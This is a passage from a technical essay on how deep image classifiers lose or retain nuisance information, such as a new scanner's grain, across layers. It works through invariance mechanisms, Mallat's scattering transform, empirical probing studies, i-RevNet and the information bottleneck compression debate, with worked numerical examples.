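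Rectification cancels differences among negative responses. If a filter gives −3 on the old scanner's film and −1 on the new one's, a ReLU turns both into 0, but it leaves responses of 1 and 3 unchanged. Normalisation can cancel a change of scale if it divides the responses to each image by their own spread. At test time, ResNet-18's batch normalisation instead subtracts the mean and divides by the spread recorded during training, so a film that is brighter than the training films stays brighter.

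Pooling turns some of the equivariance to shifts into invariance. Suppose an edge detector responds with strength 5 at the third of eight positions, which gives the row $(0,0,5,0,0,0,0,0)$. Max pooling over windows of four positions keeps the largest value in each window, so its output is $(5,0)$. Moving the edge one position to the right gives the row $(0,0,0,5,0,0,0,0)$, and the output is still $(5,0)$. If the edge moves one position further, it crosses into the next window and the output becomes $(0,5)$. Pooling again over both values gives 5 for all three rows, which is why deeper layers tolerate larger shifts. ResNet-18 averages over all positions in its grids just before the output layer, which would give 0.625 for each of these rows.

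Averaging also reduces random noise, but the ReLU before it limits how much. Suppose a filter's response to a blank region is 0 and sensor noise adds independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without the ReLU, averaging over a grid of $7 \times 7$ positions would shrink the fluctuation to $\sigma/7$. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so its outputs have a mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40\sigma$, which averaging does not reduce. The pooled feature ends up about $0.40\sigma$ too high on every image, with a fluctuation of about $0.08\sigma$. So a noisier sensor can consistently shift a late feature even though the network has averaged away nearly all of the random fluctuation.

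### How the cancellations multiply

For a sufficiently small change $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ in the image, each layer acts like a matrix, its Jacobian $\mathbf{J}_l$, which contains the rate of change of every output with respect to every input. The features after $L$ layers then move by

$$\boldsymbol\delta \approx \mathbf{J}_L \mathbf{J}_{L-1} \cdots \mathbf{J}_1 \boldsymbol\epsilon.$$

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. If each of them shrank the change by a fifth, $0.8^{13}$, or about 5.5%, of it would be left.

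This works only if the change lies in a shrinking direction at every layer. A network that moves images of different classes apart has to stretch some directions relative to others, and a nuisance that shares a direction with a class difference gets stretched too.

Shrinking the features does not by itself hide a shift from a distance score. If every feature shrinks by the same factor, the Mahalanobis distance stays the same because the covariance of the training features shrinks to match, and the kNN score stays the same because it ignores feature length. To hide a new scanner, the layers have to shrink its effect more than they shrink the ordinary differences between films of one class.

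Reducing the number of dimensions makes features insensitive to some small changes in the image, but not necessarily to a given nuisance. A colour photograph of $224 \times 224$ pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-18's penultimate layer has 512, so the Jacobian from image to features sends at least 150,016 independent directions to zero. A nuisance leaves the features unchanged to first order only if it lies entirely within the space spanned by those directions. A uniform change in brightness is a single direction, which may or may not lie in that space. Random noise spreads over all directions, including those that change the features.

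The mathematician Stéphane Mallat made the layer-by-layer picture rigorous in 2012 with the scattering transform, a network whose filters are fixed rather than trained. Its first layer convolves the image with wavelets, which are short waves of various widths and orientations, and takes the absolute value of each response. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's absolute values. At each layer, the transform outputs averages of these values over windows $2^J$ pixels wide. Without the absolute value, the averages would be near zero, because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet's response cancel. Averaging loses the detail inside each window, and the next layer's wavelets recover part of it.

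Mallat proved a bound for an image $\mathbf{x}$ and a warped copy $\mathbf{x}_\tau$, in which every point $u$ has moved by $\tau(u)$. Leaving out a term for the curvature of the warp, it has the form

$$\lVert S(\mathbf{x}_\tau) - S(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \le C \,\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \left( 2^{-J} \max_u |\tau(u)| + \max_u |\nabla \tau(u)| \right),$$

where $S$ is the transform and $C$ grows with the number of layers. For a pure shift $\nabla\tau$ is zero, so doubling the window halves the bound. For a slight stretch the last term dominates, and the features move in proportion to the amount of stretching.

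The scattering transform shows that depth can produce invariance to translation and tolerance of small warps without discarding all fine detail. For a change such as added grain from a new scanner, the theory guarantees only that the features move no further than the pixels did. A trained network lacks even that guarantee, because ordinary training does not limit how much a layer can amplify a change.

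### Changes too large for the Jacobian

A new scanner changes a film by a finite amount, and a network that is nearly flat around each training image may respond strongly a little further out. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, tested how far the Jacobian's prediction holds. They added random patterns of a chosen size $\eta$ to an image, measured how far the features moved, and divided by the movement that the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ of the whole network predicts:

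$$r_\eta(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}} \lVert f(\mathbf{x} + \eta \mathbf{u}) - f(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2}{\eta^2 \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}} \lVert \mathbf{J}\mathbf{u} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length 1, so the test amounts to adding white noise of increasing strength. A ratio of 1 means the local prediction is right, and a ratio above 1 means the features moved further than predicted.

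Szymkowiak and colleagues found a curve of the same shape in all the trained encoders they tested, both convolutional networks and transformers. The ratio stayed near 1 for very small changes, rose to a peak at an intermediate size and then fell. Untrained networks had no comparable peak, and neither did a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomised labels, although it reached 89.5% training accuracy by memorising them. The researchers conclude that the peak comes from learning structure that the images of a class share, though they do not claim to know the mechanism.

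Measurements of local sensitivity therefore tend to overstate how invariant a trained network is to moderate noise. The features can still be far from invariant when the ratio falls after its peak. Suppose the Jacobian predicts a movement of 1 unit at $\eta = 1$, and so 10 units at $\eta = 10$, where the ratio is 0.25. The squared movement is then $0.25 \times 100 = 25$, so the features have moved 5 units, which is half the predicted distance but still a long way. The ratio also averages over random directions, and a blur or a change of contrast is far from random.

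### What training adds

Data augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and recolouring of training images, is the most direct way to teach invariance. Suppose the recipe adds $\gamma \mathbf{t}$ to each image, where $\mathbf{t}$ is a fixed pattern of pixel changes and $\gamma$ is a random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For a class score $g$ with target value $y$ and a squared-error loss, a second-order expansion gives

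$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\!\left[(g(\mathbf{x} + \gamma \mathbf{t}) - y)^2\right] \approx (g(\mathbf{x}) - y)^2 + \sigma^2 (\nabla g^\top \mathbf{t})^2 + \sigma^2 (g(\mathbf{x}) - y)\, \mathbf{t}^\top \mathbf{H} \mathbf{t},$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ contains the second derivatives of $g$. The last term vanishes once the network fits the label. The middle term penalises any response of the score to $\mathbf{t}$, in proportion to how strongly the recipe varied it. A pattern that the recipe never added, such as the grain of a new scanner, brings no such penalty.

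How far a learned invariance extends beyond the training range depends on how the network achieves it. A filter whose weights sum to zero cancels any brightness offset, so even if the training recipe only uses offsets of up to 10, the filter is also invariant to an offset of 50. A unit that passes the offset on can also be invariant in training if its input before the ReLU is, for example, −12 on a normal image, because an offset of 10 raises the input only to −2 and the output stays at 0. But an offset of 50, which a badly miscalibrated machine might produce, raises the input to 38, and the unit responds.

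Two of Szymkowiak and colleagues' experiments fit this picture. A ResNet-18 trained on blurred CIFAR-10 images had a smaller peak than one trained on sharp images, and blurring the test images mostly made the peak larger. Adversarial training, which adds a small perturbation chosen to cause an error to each training image, had a much stronger effect. It reduced the squared local response about 2,000-fold, or 45-fold in distance, and moved the peak to perturbations 10 to 30 times larger. So training can make a network very flat over the range it covers. Beyond that range, even the adversarially trained networks moved further than their Jacobians predicted.

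### Units that stop responding to low-level properties

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, introduced one of the first direct tests of invariance in deep networks. They regarded each hidden unit as a detector that fires when its value passes a threshold, and set the threshold so that the unit fired on about 1% of random inputs. They then found the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed them slightly, and measured how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is this local firing rate divided by the global one,

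$$S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)}.$$

With $G = 0.01$, a unit that fires on every transformed input scores 100, and one that fires on them no more often than on random inputs scores 1. The denominator prevents a unit from scoring well by firing all the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues used natural videos, shot at sixty frames per second, of translation, rotation in the image plane and rotation in depth. For each patch that excited a unit, they tested the same patch up to five frames earlier and later. Most of their networks were stacked autoencoders, which learn without labels, one layer at a time, to reconstruct their own input. Depth increased invariance only modestly. Regularisation had a larger effect, raising a single layer's score from 25.88 without any to 32.41 with the best setting of sparsity and weight decay. A convolutional deep belief network, which includes pooling after each of its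 two layers, gained far more from depth. The conference's abstract for *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* makes the stronger claim that autoencoders become invariant to increasingly complex transformations with depth. The scores better support the more cautious view that stacking layers adds little invariance by itself and built-in pooling adds a lot.

Neither kind of network learned from labels, so these results don't test the claim that training on classes steers the cancellation. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) tested that claim in *Prune and distill*, using VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They sampled 250 units from each layer and ran 1,500 validation photographs through the network. For each unit, they computed four properties of the part of the photograph that can influence it: the mean brightness, the contrast, the orientation of the strongest edge, and the orientations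 of the two strongest edges, which stand for a corner. They then estimated the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the property $X$ and the unit's activation $Y$ and divided it by the entropy $H(X)$, which gives the share of the uncertainty about the property that the unit's activation removes.

Information about each property changed differently with depth. Brightness information fell steadily from the first layer, and training caused a large loss in that layer because trained filters have weights that sum to nearly zero. Contrast information rose to a peak at the third convolutional layer and then dropped steeply. Information about edges and corners peaked at the fifth, after which corner information declined more slowly than edge information. Information about the object's category stayed low through about the first half of the network and rose sharply at the end.

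An untrained VGG-16 showed no such peaks, and in the deeper layers of the trained network, information about contrast and edge orientation fell below the untrained level. Muratore and colleagues then built hybrids with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. In these hybrids, contrast information kept rising through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. So the architecture alone does not remove contrast from the units, and it takes training for the later layers to do so after the early layers have made contrast easier to read.

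This is the best evidence for the layer-by-layer account, but it is about single units. Suppose one unit's activation is $s + n$ and another's is $s - n$, where the signal $s$ is useful for classification and has a standard deviation of 10, and the nuisance $n$ has a standard deviation of 1. Each unit's correlation with the nuisance has a magnitude of only about 0.1. Yet half the difference between the two units equals $n$, so a linear probe on both recovers the nuisance perfectly. Muratore and colleagues did test groups of units, but for image category, not for nuisances. Their photographs also came from ImageNet, so brightness and contrast varied only as much as they do in ordinary pictures, and the results do not show how the late units respond to contrast outside that range.

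### Object properties that become easier to read

Some studies have found that properties irrelevant to the category become easier to decode with depth, the opposite of what the account predicts. The best known used recordings from macaque monkeys that looked at objects of varying position, size and pose against complex backgrounds. Linear decoders predicted these properties better from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, than from the earlier area V4. A feedforward network trained only to categorise objects showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best predictions for every property tested. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) contrasts findings of this kind with the influential theory that the neural representations behind object recognition are insensitive to anything irrelevant to an object's identity.

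Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, reanalysed the macaque recordings with a different measure. They divided the range of a property such as size into $P = 5$ intervals. In each interval they collected the neural responses to 15 images in which the other properties and the background varied freely. They then projected the responses at random into fewer and fewer dimensions and looked for the smallest number, $N_{\text{crit}}$, at which a linear readout within a fixed error tolerance still existed at least half of the time. The regression capacity is

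$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_{\text{crit}}}.$$

A high capacity means a readout needs few neurons. Capacity for size, horizontal position and vertical position rose from the image pixels to V4, and again from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. This agrees with the original result, which therefore did not depend on one decoding method, though both analyses use the same recordings.

Processing an image can't add information about an object's position, because the pixels already determine it, but it can make the position easier to read out linearly. The pixel values that mark a dog at the left edge of a photograph depend on the dog's colour, the lighting and the background, so no fixed weighted sum of pixels can detect that position in every photograph. Several layers of processing can produce features from which a fixed weighted sum can detect it.

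A category-trained network may also keep such properties because they help to identify the category. For example, if images of handwritten 6s and 9s are upright or upside down at random, orientation alone carries no information about the digit. But a shape with its loop at the bottom is a 6 if the image is upright and a 9 if it is upside down, so a network that removed orientation early could not tell the two digits apart.

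Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, found evidence that networks use such properties. They trained small recurrent networks to recognise 20 kinds of digits and clothing among scattered fragments of other objects. The networks processed each image in four passes, feeding activity from later layers back to earlier ones. Linear readouts could decode the object's location, orientation and scale in every layer. Their accuracy, averaged over layers and properties, rose from 65.2% on the first pass to 84.9% on the fourth, compared with 50% for guessing.

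To test whether the information mattered, Thorat and colleagues replaced the feedback with feedback from an image in which the object had, for example, a different location. This reduced classification accuracy more than a control disturbance of the same size did. Feeding wrong location signals back to the input reduced accuracy on the third and fourth passes, when the network was filtering out most of the clutter. But the networks had only three layers, and every property took only two values, both common in training.

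Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether a network's features encode position within the image. They froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet and trained a single convolutional layer on their feature maps to output a ramp rising from left to right across the image. On natural photographs, the rank correlation between the output and the true ramp was 0.742 with VGG-16's features and 0.933 with ResNet-152's, compared with 0.012 when the same layer was applied directly to the pixels. On plain white images, the correlations were 0.873 with VGG-16's features and 0.994 with ResNet-152's.

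Islam and colleagues attribute this to zero-padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around their input to preserve the grid size. Filters near the border respond to this artificial edge, and each further layer carries the effect inwards. Equivariance therefore breaks down near the border, so shifting an object need not shift its features exactly. Their readout combined feature maps from five depths, taken before the final averaging, so it does not show how much position information remains in the penultimate feature vector.

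The conflict with Muratore and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different properties. Brightness, contrast and edge orientation are statistics of the pixels in a patch. Position, size and pose are properties of an object, and a network can only estimate them well once it no longer depends on the lighting and background. Losing information about the patch can therefore help the network represent the object. The decoders in the macaque and recurrent-network studies also combined many units, while the VGG-16 analysis examined one unit at a time. Training linear probes for contrast and object position on the same layers of one network would show whether the results differ because of the properties measured or the decoding method.

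For nuisance shift, the distinction suggests that a late layer should keep signs of a new object or an unusual pose and lose slight changes in grain or exposure. The missed pacemakers are hard to reconcile with this, unless the last hidden layer did contain some information about them that the distance score failed to detect.

### Kept in the features, cancelled at the output

A class score can be insensitive to the background of a photograph even when the features change with it. In the preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) tested this by blending natural textures into the background of bird photographs at 5% strength, leaving the bird's pixels unchanged. The method splits a layer's channels into four blocks and estimates the effect of the edit twice, once from a single block and once from all the other channels. If every part of the layer contains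 information about the edit, the two estimates should agree more closely when they come from the same image than when they come from two different images with the same edit.

They did so in all four blocks at each of the three layers tested. The advantage of matching images, measured as a cosine (1 when two estimates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated), was 0.56 to 0.60 at the third stage of a ResNet-18, about 0.40 to 0.42 early in the fourth, and 0.87 to 0.88 in the middle of a vision transformer. Shu also tried a weaker change, a slight warm or cool tint on some background pixels, in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of pets. Probes on single blocks identified the tint correctly in 56% to 61% of 442 images, where guessing gives 50%, so a faint trace of this colour change, a pixel statistic, remained.

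The final linear layer can then cancel what the features keep. Shu sorted the 512 penultimate channels of the pet classifier by the sign of their weight for the predicted class and added up what each group contributed to the change in the class score, $U_+$ and $U_-$. The index

$$R = \frac{(U_+ + U_-)^2}{U_+^2 + U_-^2}$$

is above 1 when the groups reinforce each other and below 1 when they cancel. Over 444 photographs it averaged 1.089 for changes to the animal and 0.906 for changes to the background. Random splits of the channels into two groups of the same sizes gave an index about 0.79 higher for the background, so the cancellation does depend on the learned weights.

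The cancellation is weak, however. Contributions of +1 and −0.05 would already give an index of 0.90, and 178 of the 444 photographs showed no cancellation of the background. A similar measure, applied to computational pathways instead of channels, showed a Swin transformer reinforcing background textures instead of cancelling them. A vision transformer cancelled them, but it cancelled random disturbances just as strongly, so the effect was not specific to the background.

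This protection can fail under a nuisance shift such as blur. When Shu blurred the pet photographs, the index for background changes fell from 0.906 to 0.619, so cancellation became stronger in relative terms. But the squared net effect of the background on the score rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. The weights that balance the two groups on sharp images did not keep the background's influence small on blurred ones.

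A distance score is computed from the penultimate features, before the output weights are applied, so cancellation at the output cannot hide a background change from it. The change still moves those features. If the score misses it, either the score gives that movement little weight or the shifted features overlap with the training features.

Another of Shu's measurements shows that such movement can be hard to detect even with a linear probe. For each pair of textures, Shu computed the average direction in which swapping one for the other moved the bird classifier's final features. On new images, this direction accounted for only 1.52% of the squared size of the response, so the same edit moved different photographs in largely different directions. A linear probe relies on one direction that all shifted images share, so it could miss a shift like this even if every image had moved. A new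 scanner affects all films in much the same way, so it is more likely than a background texture to produce a common direction.

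## The information bottleneck explanation

In the layer-by-layer account, a network needs a separate mechanism to remove each nuisance, such as a filter whose weights sum to zero to remove brightness. According to the information bottleneck explanation, training on labels leads a network to keep what predicts the label and drop everything else about the image, including every nuisance. If so, the late layers should lose the new scanner's contrast and grain regardless of which filters remove them.

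### Counting what a layer keeps

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to record its value, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and a yes-or-no property that holds for half of the images has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the drop in one variable's entropy when another becomes known:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X).$$

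Mutual information counts every kind of dependence and is zero only if the two variables are independent. A layer may therefore hold a full bit of information about blur in a form that neither a linear probe nor a distance score can detect.

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. Once $Z_1$ is known, $Z_2$ therefore reveals nothing more about the image $X$. Splitting the joint information in two ways gives

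$$I(X;Z_1,Z_2) = I(X;Z_1) + \underbrace{I(X;Z_2 \mid Z_1)}_{=\,0} = I(X;Z_2) + \underbrace{I(X;Z_1 \mid Z_2)}_{\ge\, 0},$$

and so $I(X;Z_2) \le I(X;Z_1)$. This is the data processing inequality. It also holds with a nuisance in place of the image, so if one layer has lost all trace of the scanner, no later layer can recover it. In a ResNet, whose shortcut connections bypass some layers, the inequality applies from block to block.

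The inequality permits equality, however. Depth can only lose information about the input, but nothing so far says that it must. The missing ingredient is an objective that rewards loss, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = H(y \mid z) + \beta\, I(z;x),$$

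where $z$ is the layer's output and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit that $z$ keeps about the image. The usual cross-entropy loss corresponds to the term $H(y \mid z)$ and contains no penalty on $I(z;x)$. The explanation therefore needs ordinary training to supply the penalty by some other route. Achille and Soatto propose one: random noise during training limits how much the weights can store about the training set, and this in turn limits how much the features can hold about an image.

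### How much nuisance fits in ten bits

Achille and Soatto also worked out how much a layer can know about a nuisance. Let $n$ be a nuisance, independent of the label $y$, that influences $z$ only through the image $x$. Call $z$ sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the image does, $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$. Because $z$ depends on $y$ and $n$ only through $x$, the data processing inequality gives

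$$I(z;\,y,n) \le I(z;x).$$

The left side splits into $I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n)$. Since $y$ and $n$ are independent, knowing the nuisance can only make $z$ more informative about the label, so $I(z;y \mid n) \ge I(z;y)$, which equals $I(x;y)$ by sufficiency. Substituting gives the bound:

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten equally common classes and the image determines the label, so $I(x;y) = 3.32$ bits. A layer that keeps 10 bits about the image may hold up to $10 - 3.32 = 6.68$ bits about nuisances. Recording whether a photograph is blurred takes 1 bit if half of the photographs are blurred, and about 0.29 bits if one in twenty is. In the first case, the bound forces the layer to lose some of this information only when $I(z;x)$ falls below 4.32 bits.

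Ten bits is also very little, corresponding to 1,024 equally likely outputs that the next layer can distinguish. If a network gives each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images its own feature vector, the layer holds $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits about which training image it received. The class accounts for 3.3 of those bits, which leaves room for 12.3 bits of nuisance.

Achille and Soatto add a partial converse. There is always some nuisance that comes within a small residual of the bound, and the residual is zero when the image determines the label. That nuisance may be everything about the image except its class. So a sufficient layer is invariant to all nuisances exactly when it keeps no more information than the label requires. If it keeps a few extra bits, they could encode the scanner, the patient's position or anything else, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

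The effect is visible when a researcher imposes the penalty deliberately. Achille and Soatto trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in celebrity portraits at several values of $\beta$, then trained a second network to generate faces from the features. At low $\beta$, the generated face matched the original, including the background. At high $\beta$, it kept the hair colour, sex and expression but had a new background and hairstyle. The penalty could remove information about backgrounds and hairstyles because they vary across the training portraits.

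### The compression phase

Researchers began to dispute in 2017 whether ordinary training does the same. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that it does, in two phases. While the network learns to fit the labels, each layer gains information about both the input and the label. In a longer compression phase that follows, the layers lose information about the input. The experiments used a small network whose layers narrow from 12 units to 2, trained on 4,096 equally likely input patterns. Its units used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 bins and counted the combinations of bins that occurred.

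Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same result in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

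A single unit can explain the difference. Suppose the input $X$ is a standard Gaussian and the activity is $\tanh(wX)$. When the weight $w$ is small, all activities lie near zero in a few bins. As $w$ grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When $w$ is very large, nearly every activity is close to −1 or 1, so only the two end bins are occupied and the estimate falls back to about 1 bit. A ReLU is flat on only one side, so half of the inputs go into the zero bin while the others spread out further as $w$ grows, and the estimate keeps rising. Training usually enlarges the weights, and with tanh units this alone can produce a compression phase.

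Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, but Saxe and colleagues found similar compression when each update used the whole training set. They also found that some networks generalised well without compressing.

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on inputs in which only some dimensions determined the answer. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant dimensions, even though their total information about the input rose. This loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase. So a network can lose information about a nuisance without any overall compression, and total information is a poor guide to what happened to a given nuisance. Here too, the irrelevant dimensions varied during training.

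### An infinite quantity and a finite estimate

A unit's activity is a continuous number that the network computes from the image without any randomness, so in principle its decimal places can identify the image exactly. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that, for networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite if the inputs are continuous and, for almost any choice of weights, equals the entropy of the list if they come from a finite list. For the 4,096 patterns, that is 12 bits throughout training. Any rise and fall on the published curves must therefore come from the bins, and when Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened out at this constant.

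The proof does not cover ReLU, which maps all negative values to zero and so can map two images to the same activations. This is probably rare in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues examined a small tanh network for handwritten digits, in which pooling could also merge images. Even when they recorded only whether each unit was above zero, the 10,000 test images still gave almost 10,000 different patterns in the hidden layers at every stage of training.

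To find out what the binned estimate measures, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite. In the digit network, the average number of validation errors was 50 both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, so networks with a little noise are a reasonable model of ordinary ones. Their simplest example is one noisy tanh unit with four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. When training has spread the four outputs well apart, the output identifies the input and carries 2 bits of information. As the weight grows further, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 all approach −1 and become indistinguishable under the noise. The output then identifies only the class, and since the classes have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the information falls to 0.81 bits.

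Information also fell in the larger networks when features of the same class clustered together, as they do in neural collapse. Constraining the weight matrices to be nearly orthogonal prevented both the clustering and the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, so compression was not necessary for generalising well on this task.

A layer can cluster its activities tightly without losing the information needed to detect a shift. Suppose a feature varies within a class with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the new scanner moves it by 0.03. Bins of width 0.067, as in the original experiment, will usually put old and new films together, so the binned estimate does not reflect the change. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the shift along this feature is three standard deviations. The binned estimate also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every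 activity in a layer lets bins of fixed width resolve about one more bit per unit but leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged.

### Networks that discard nothing

If discarding information were necessary for good classification, a network that cannot discard any should classify badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network. Each block splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

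$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b),$$

where $F$ is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. (The full version also reorders the entries.) To run the block backwards, one reads off $b = a'$ and subtracts, $a = b' - F(a')$. With $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $F(b) = b^2$, the output is $(5, 28)$, and $28 - 25$ gives back the 3. $F$ itself need not be invertible. Where other networks shrink the grid by pooling, i-RevNet moves neighbouring positions into separate channels, so every number survives.

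On ImageNet, one version of i-RevNet had the same top-1 error as a 50-layer ResNet, 24.7%, but used 181 million parameters instead of 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters that never expands the image had an error of 26.7%. Running it backwards from its last convolutional layer reproduced the validation images with a relative error of about 3 in a million.

Jacobsen and colleagues also found that both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbor classifier separated the classes steadily better with depth. The network had contracted the differences within classes without erasing them. For one typical photograph, they computed how strongly the last layer responds to small changes in each direction of image space. The strongest 1,000 of about 150,000 directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the strongest 10,000 for 97%. A nuisance in one of the remaining directions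 barely changes the features, although an exact inverse could still recover it.

This refutes the claim that a deep classifier must lose information on the way to its last convolutional layer. It is weaker evidence about the penultimate vector that distance scores use, because i-RevNet ends by averaging over positions and applying a ReLU, like other networks, and these steps are not invertible. All the loss that the bottleneck theory predicts could happen in these steps, which is where Anthony and Kamnitsas found that pacemaker detection got worse. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test the network on shifted images.

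### The defenders' replies and newer estimates

Defenders of the compression phase attributed its absence in ReLU networks to the estimator. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces fixed bins with bins that follow the distribution of each layer's activity. On the same ReLU network, fixed bins showed less compression than adaptive ones. This counters the claim that ReLU networks never compress, but it also shows that the result depends on the bins, and adaptive bins still measure how clustered the features are. Goldfeld and colleagues constructed a two-unit example with a leaky ReLU, which has no flat side, and the example compressed when its inputs clustered.

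Another reply is to change the network so that the quantity is well defined. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) lists several ways to do this, including adding noise to the activations or weights, changing the objective, and using a different measure of information. *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (2021) uses networks that compute with low-precision numbers. Each unit can take only a few values, so one can count a layer's states exactly without choosing bins afterwards.

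Recent work has not settled the matter. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats the compression phase as established and compares its timing with grokking, in which networks that had only memorised their training data suddenly improve late in training. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory, partly because the compression term is constant or infinite in deterministic networks. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the information in terms of within-class variance, which makes its explanation similar to Goldfeld and colleagues' account based on clusters.

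*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) is the most sceptical of the recent papers. It studies networks whose units take only two values, so the information is finite, but estimating it still takes enough data. An estimate based on counts from 10,000 images cannot exceed $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, however much information a wide layer holds. The paper shows that such estimates level off as the dimension grows, and concludes that many earlier analyses are unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists.

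Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a similar warning sign in a 2023 analysis of VGG16 by Wickstrøm and colleagues, which found a compression phase. The mutual information estimates violated the data processing inequality at one layer. True mutual information cannot violate it, so at least one of the estimates was wrong.

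Spiridonov and colleagues use linear reconstruction instead of mutual information. They feed ImageNet photographs to a trained network and fit a linear decoder that takes a convolutional layer's output at one position and reconstructs the small patch of input the layer read there. They measure $R^2$, the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers on new images. In seven of nine networks, including ResNet18 and VGG16, $R^2$ was close to 1 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position and only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last such layer. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and the last such layer in EfficientNet-B0 reached 0.79.

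Much of this loss with depth follows from the shape of the layers, although it resembles what the bottleneck theory predicts. Spiridonov and colleagues divided the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance of a layer's input patches by the layer's number of output channels. Where this ratio was below 1, $R^2$ was close to 1 at any depth. Recovery fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91 depending on the network. They also replaced each trained layer in turn with a random one. Training lowered recovery relative to random weights in some architectures and raised it in others, whereas a general pressure to compress should have lowered it in all of them.

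$R^2$ is also a crude measure of whether a layer keeps a nuisance, because it weights every direction by its variance. If the scanner's grain accounts for 1% of the variance, a layer with an $R^2$ of 0.99 may have lost it completely, and a layer with an $R^2$ of 0.3 may have kept it. Each score also describes only how one layer treats its own input, so the scores do not show how much of the original image remains at the last layer.

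### A nuisance that never varied

The explanation would have a gap even with a perfect estimator, because mutual information is an average over a distribution of images. Let $n$ be the scanner, old or new. All of the hospital's training films came from the old one, so $H(n) = 0$. Since $I(z;n)$ cannot exceed $H(n)$, every layer has zero bits of information about the scanner, and so do the raw pixels. Zero mutual information on the training distribution therefore doesn't show that a layer has discarded information about the scanner.

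For detection, $I(z;n)$ should be measured over a mixture, for example half films from the old scanner and half from the new, where $n$ has an entropy of 1 bit. Its value on the mixture limits every detector that reads the layer. By Fano's inequality, if the layer holds only half a bit about the scanner, any such detector will be wrong on at least 11% of films. The data processing inequality also holds on the mixture, and so does Achille and Soatto's bound as long as $z$ still predicts the label as well as the image does. But the layer learns to drop surplus information through training, which used only films from the old scanner, so nothing implies that it also drops surplus information from the new scanner's films.

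Suppose $s$ is the part of a film that determines the diagnosis and $g$ is the film's grain, which lies between 0 and 10 in every training film. One network computes the feature $z = s$, and another computes $z = s + \max(0, g - 10)$. The two features are identical on the training films, so the networks have the same loss, the same $I(z;x)$ and the same value of the bottleneck objective. When the new scanner produces a grain of 50, the first feature is still $s$, but the second is $s + 40$. The theory describes both networks equally well, but only the second network's feature reveals the new scanner.

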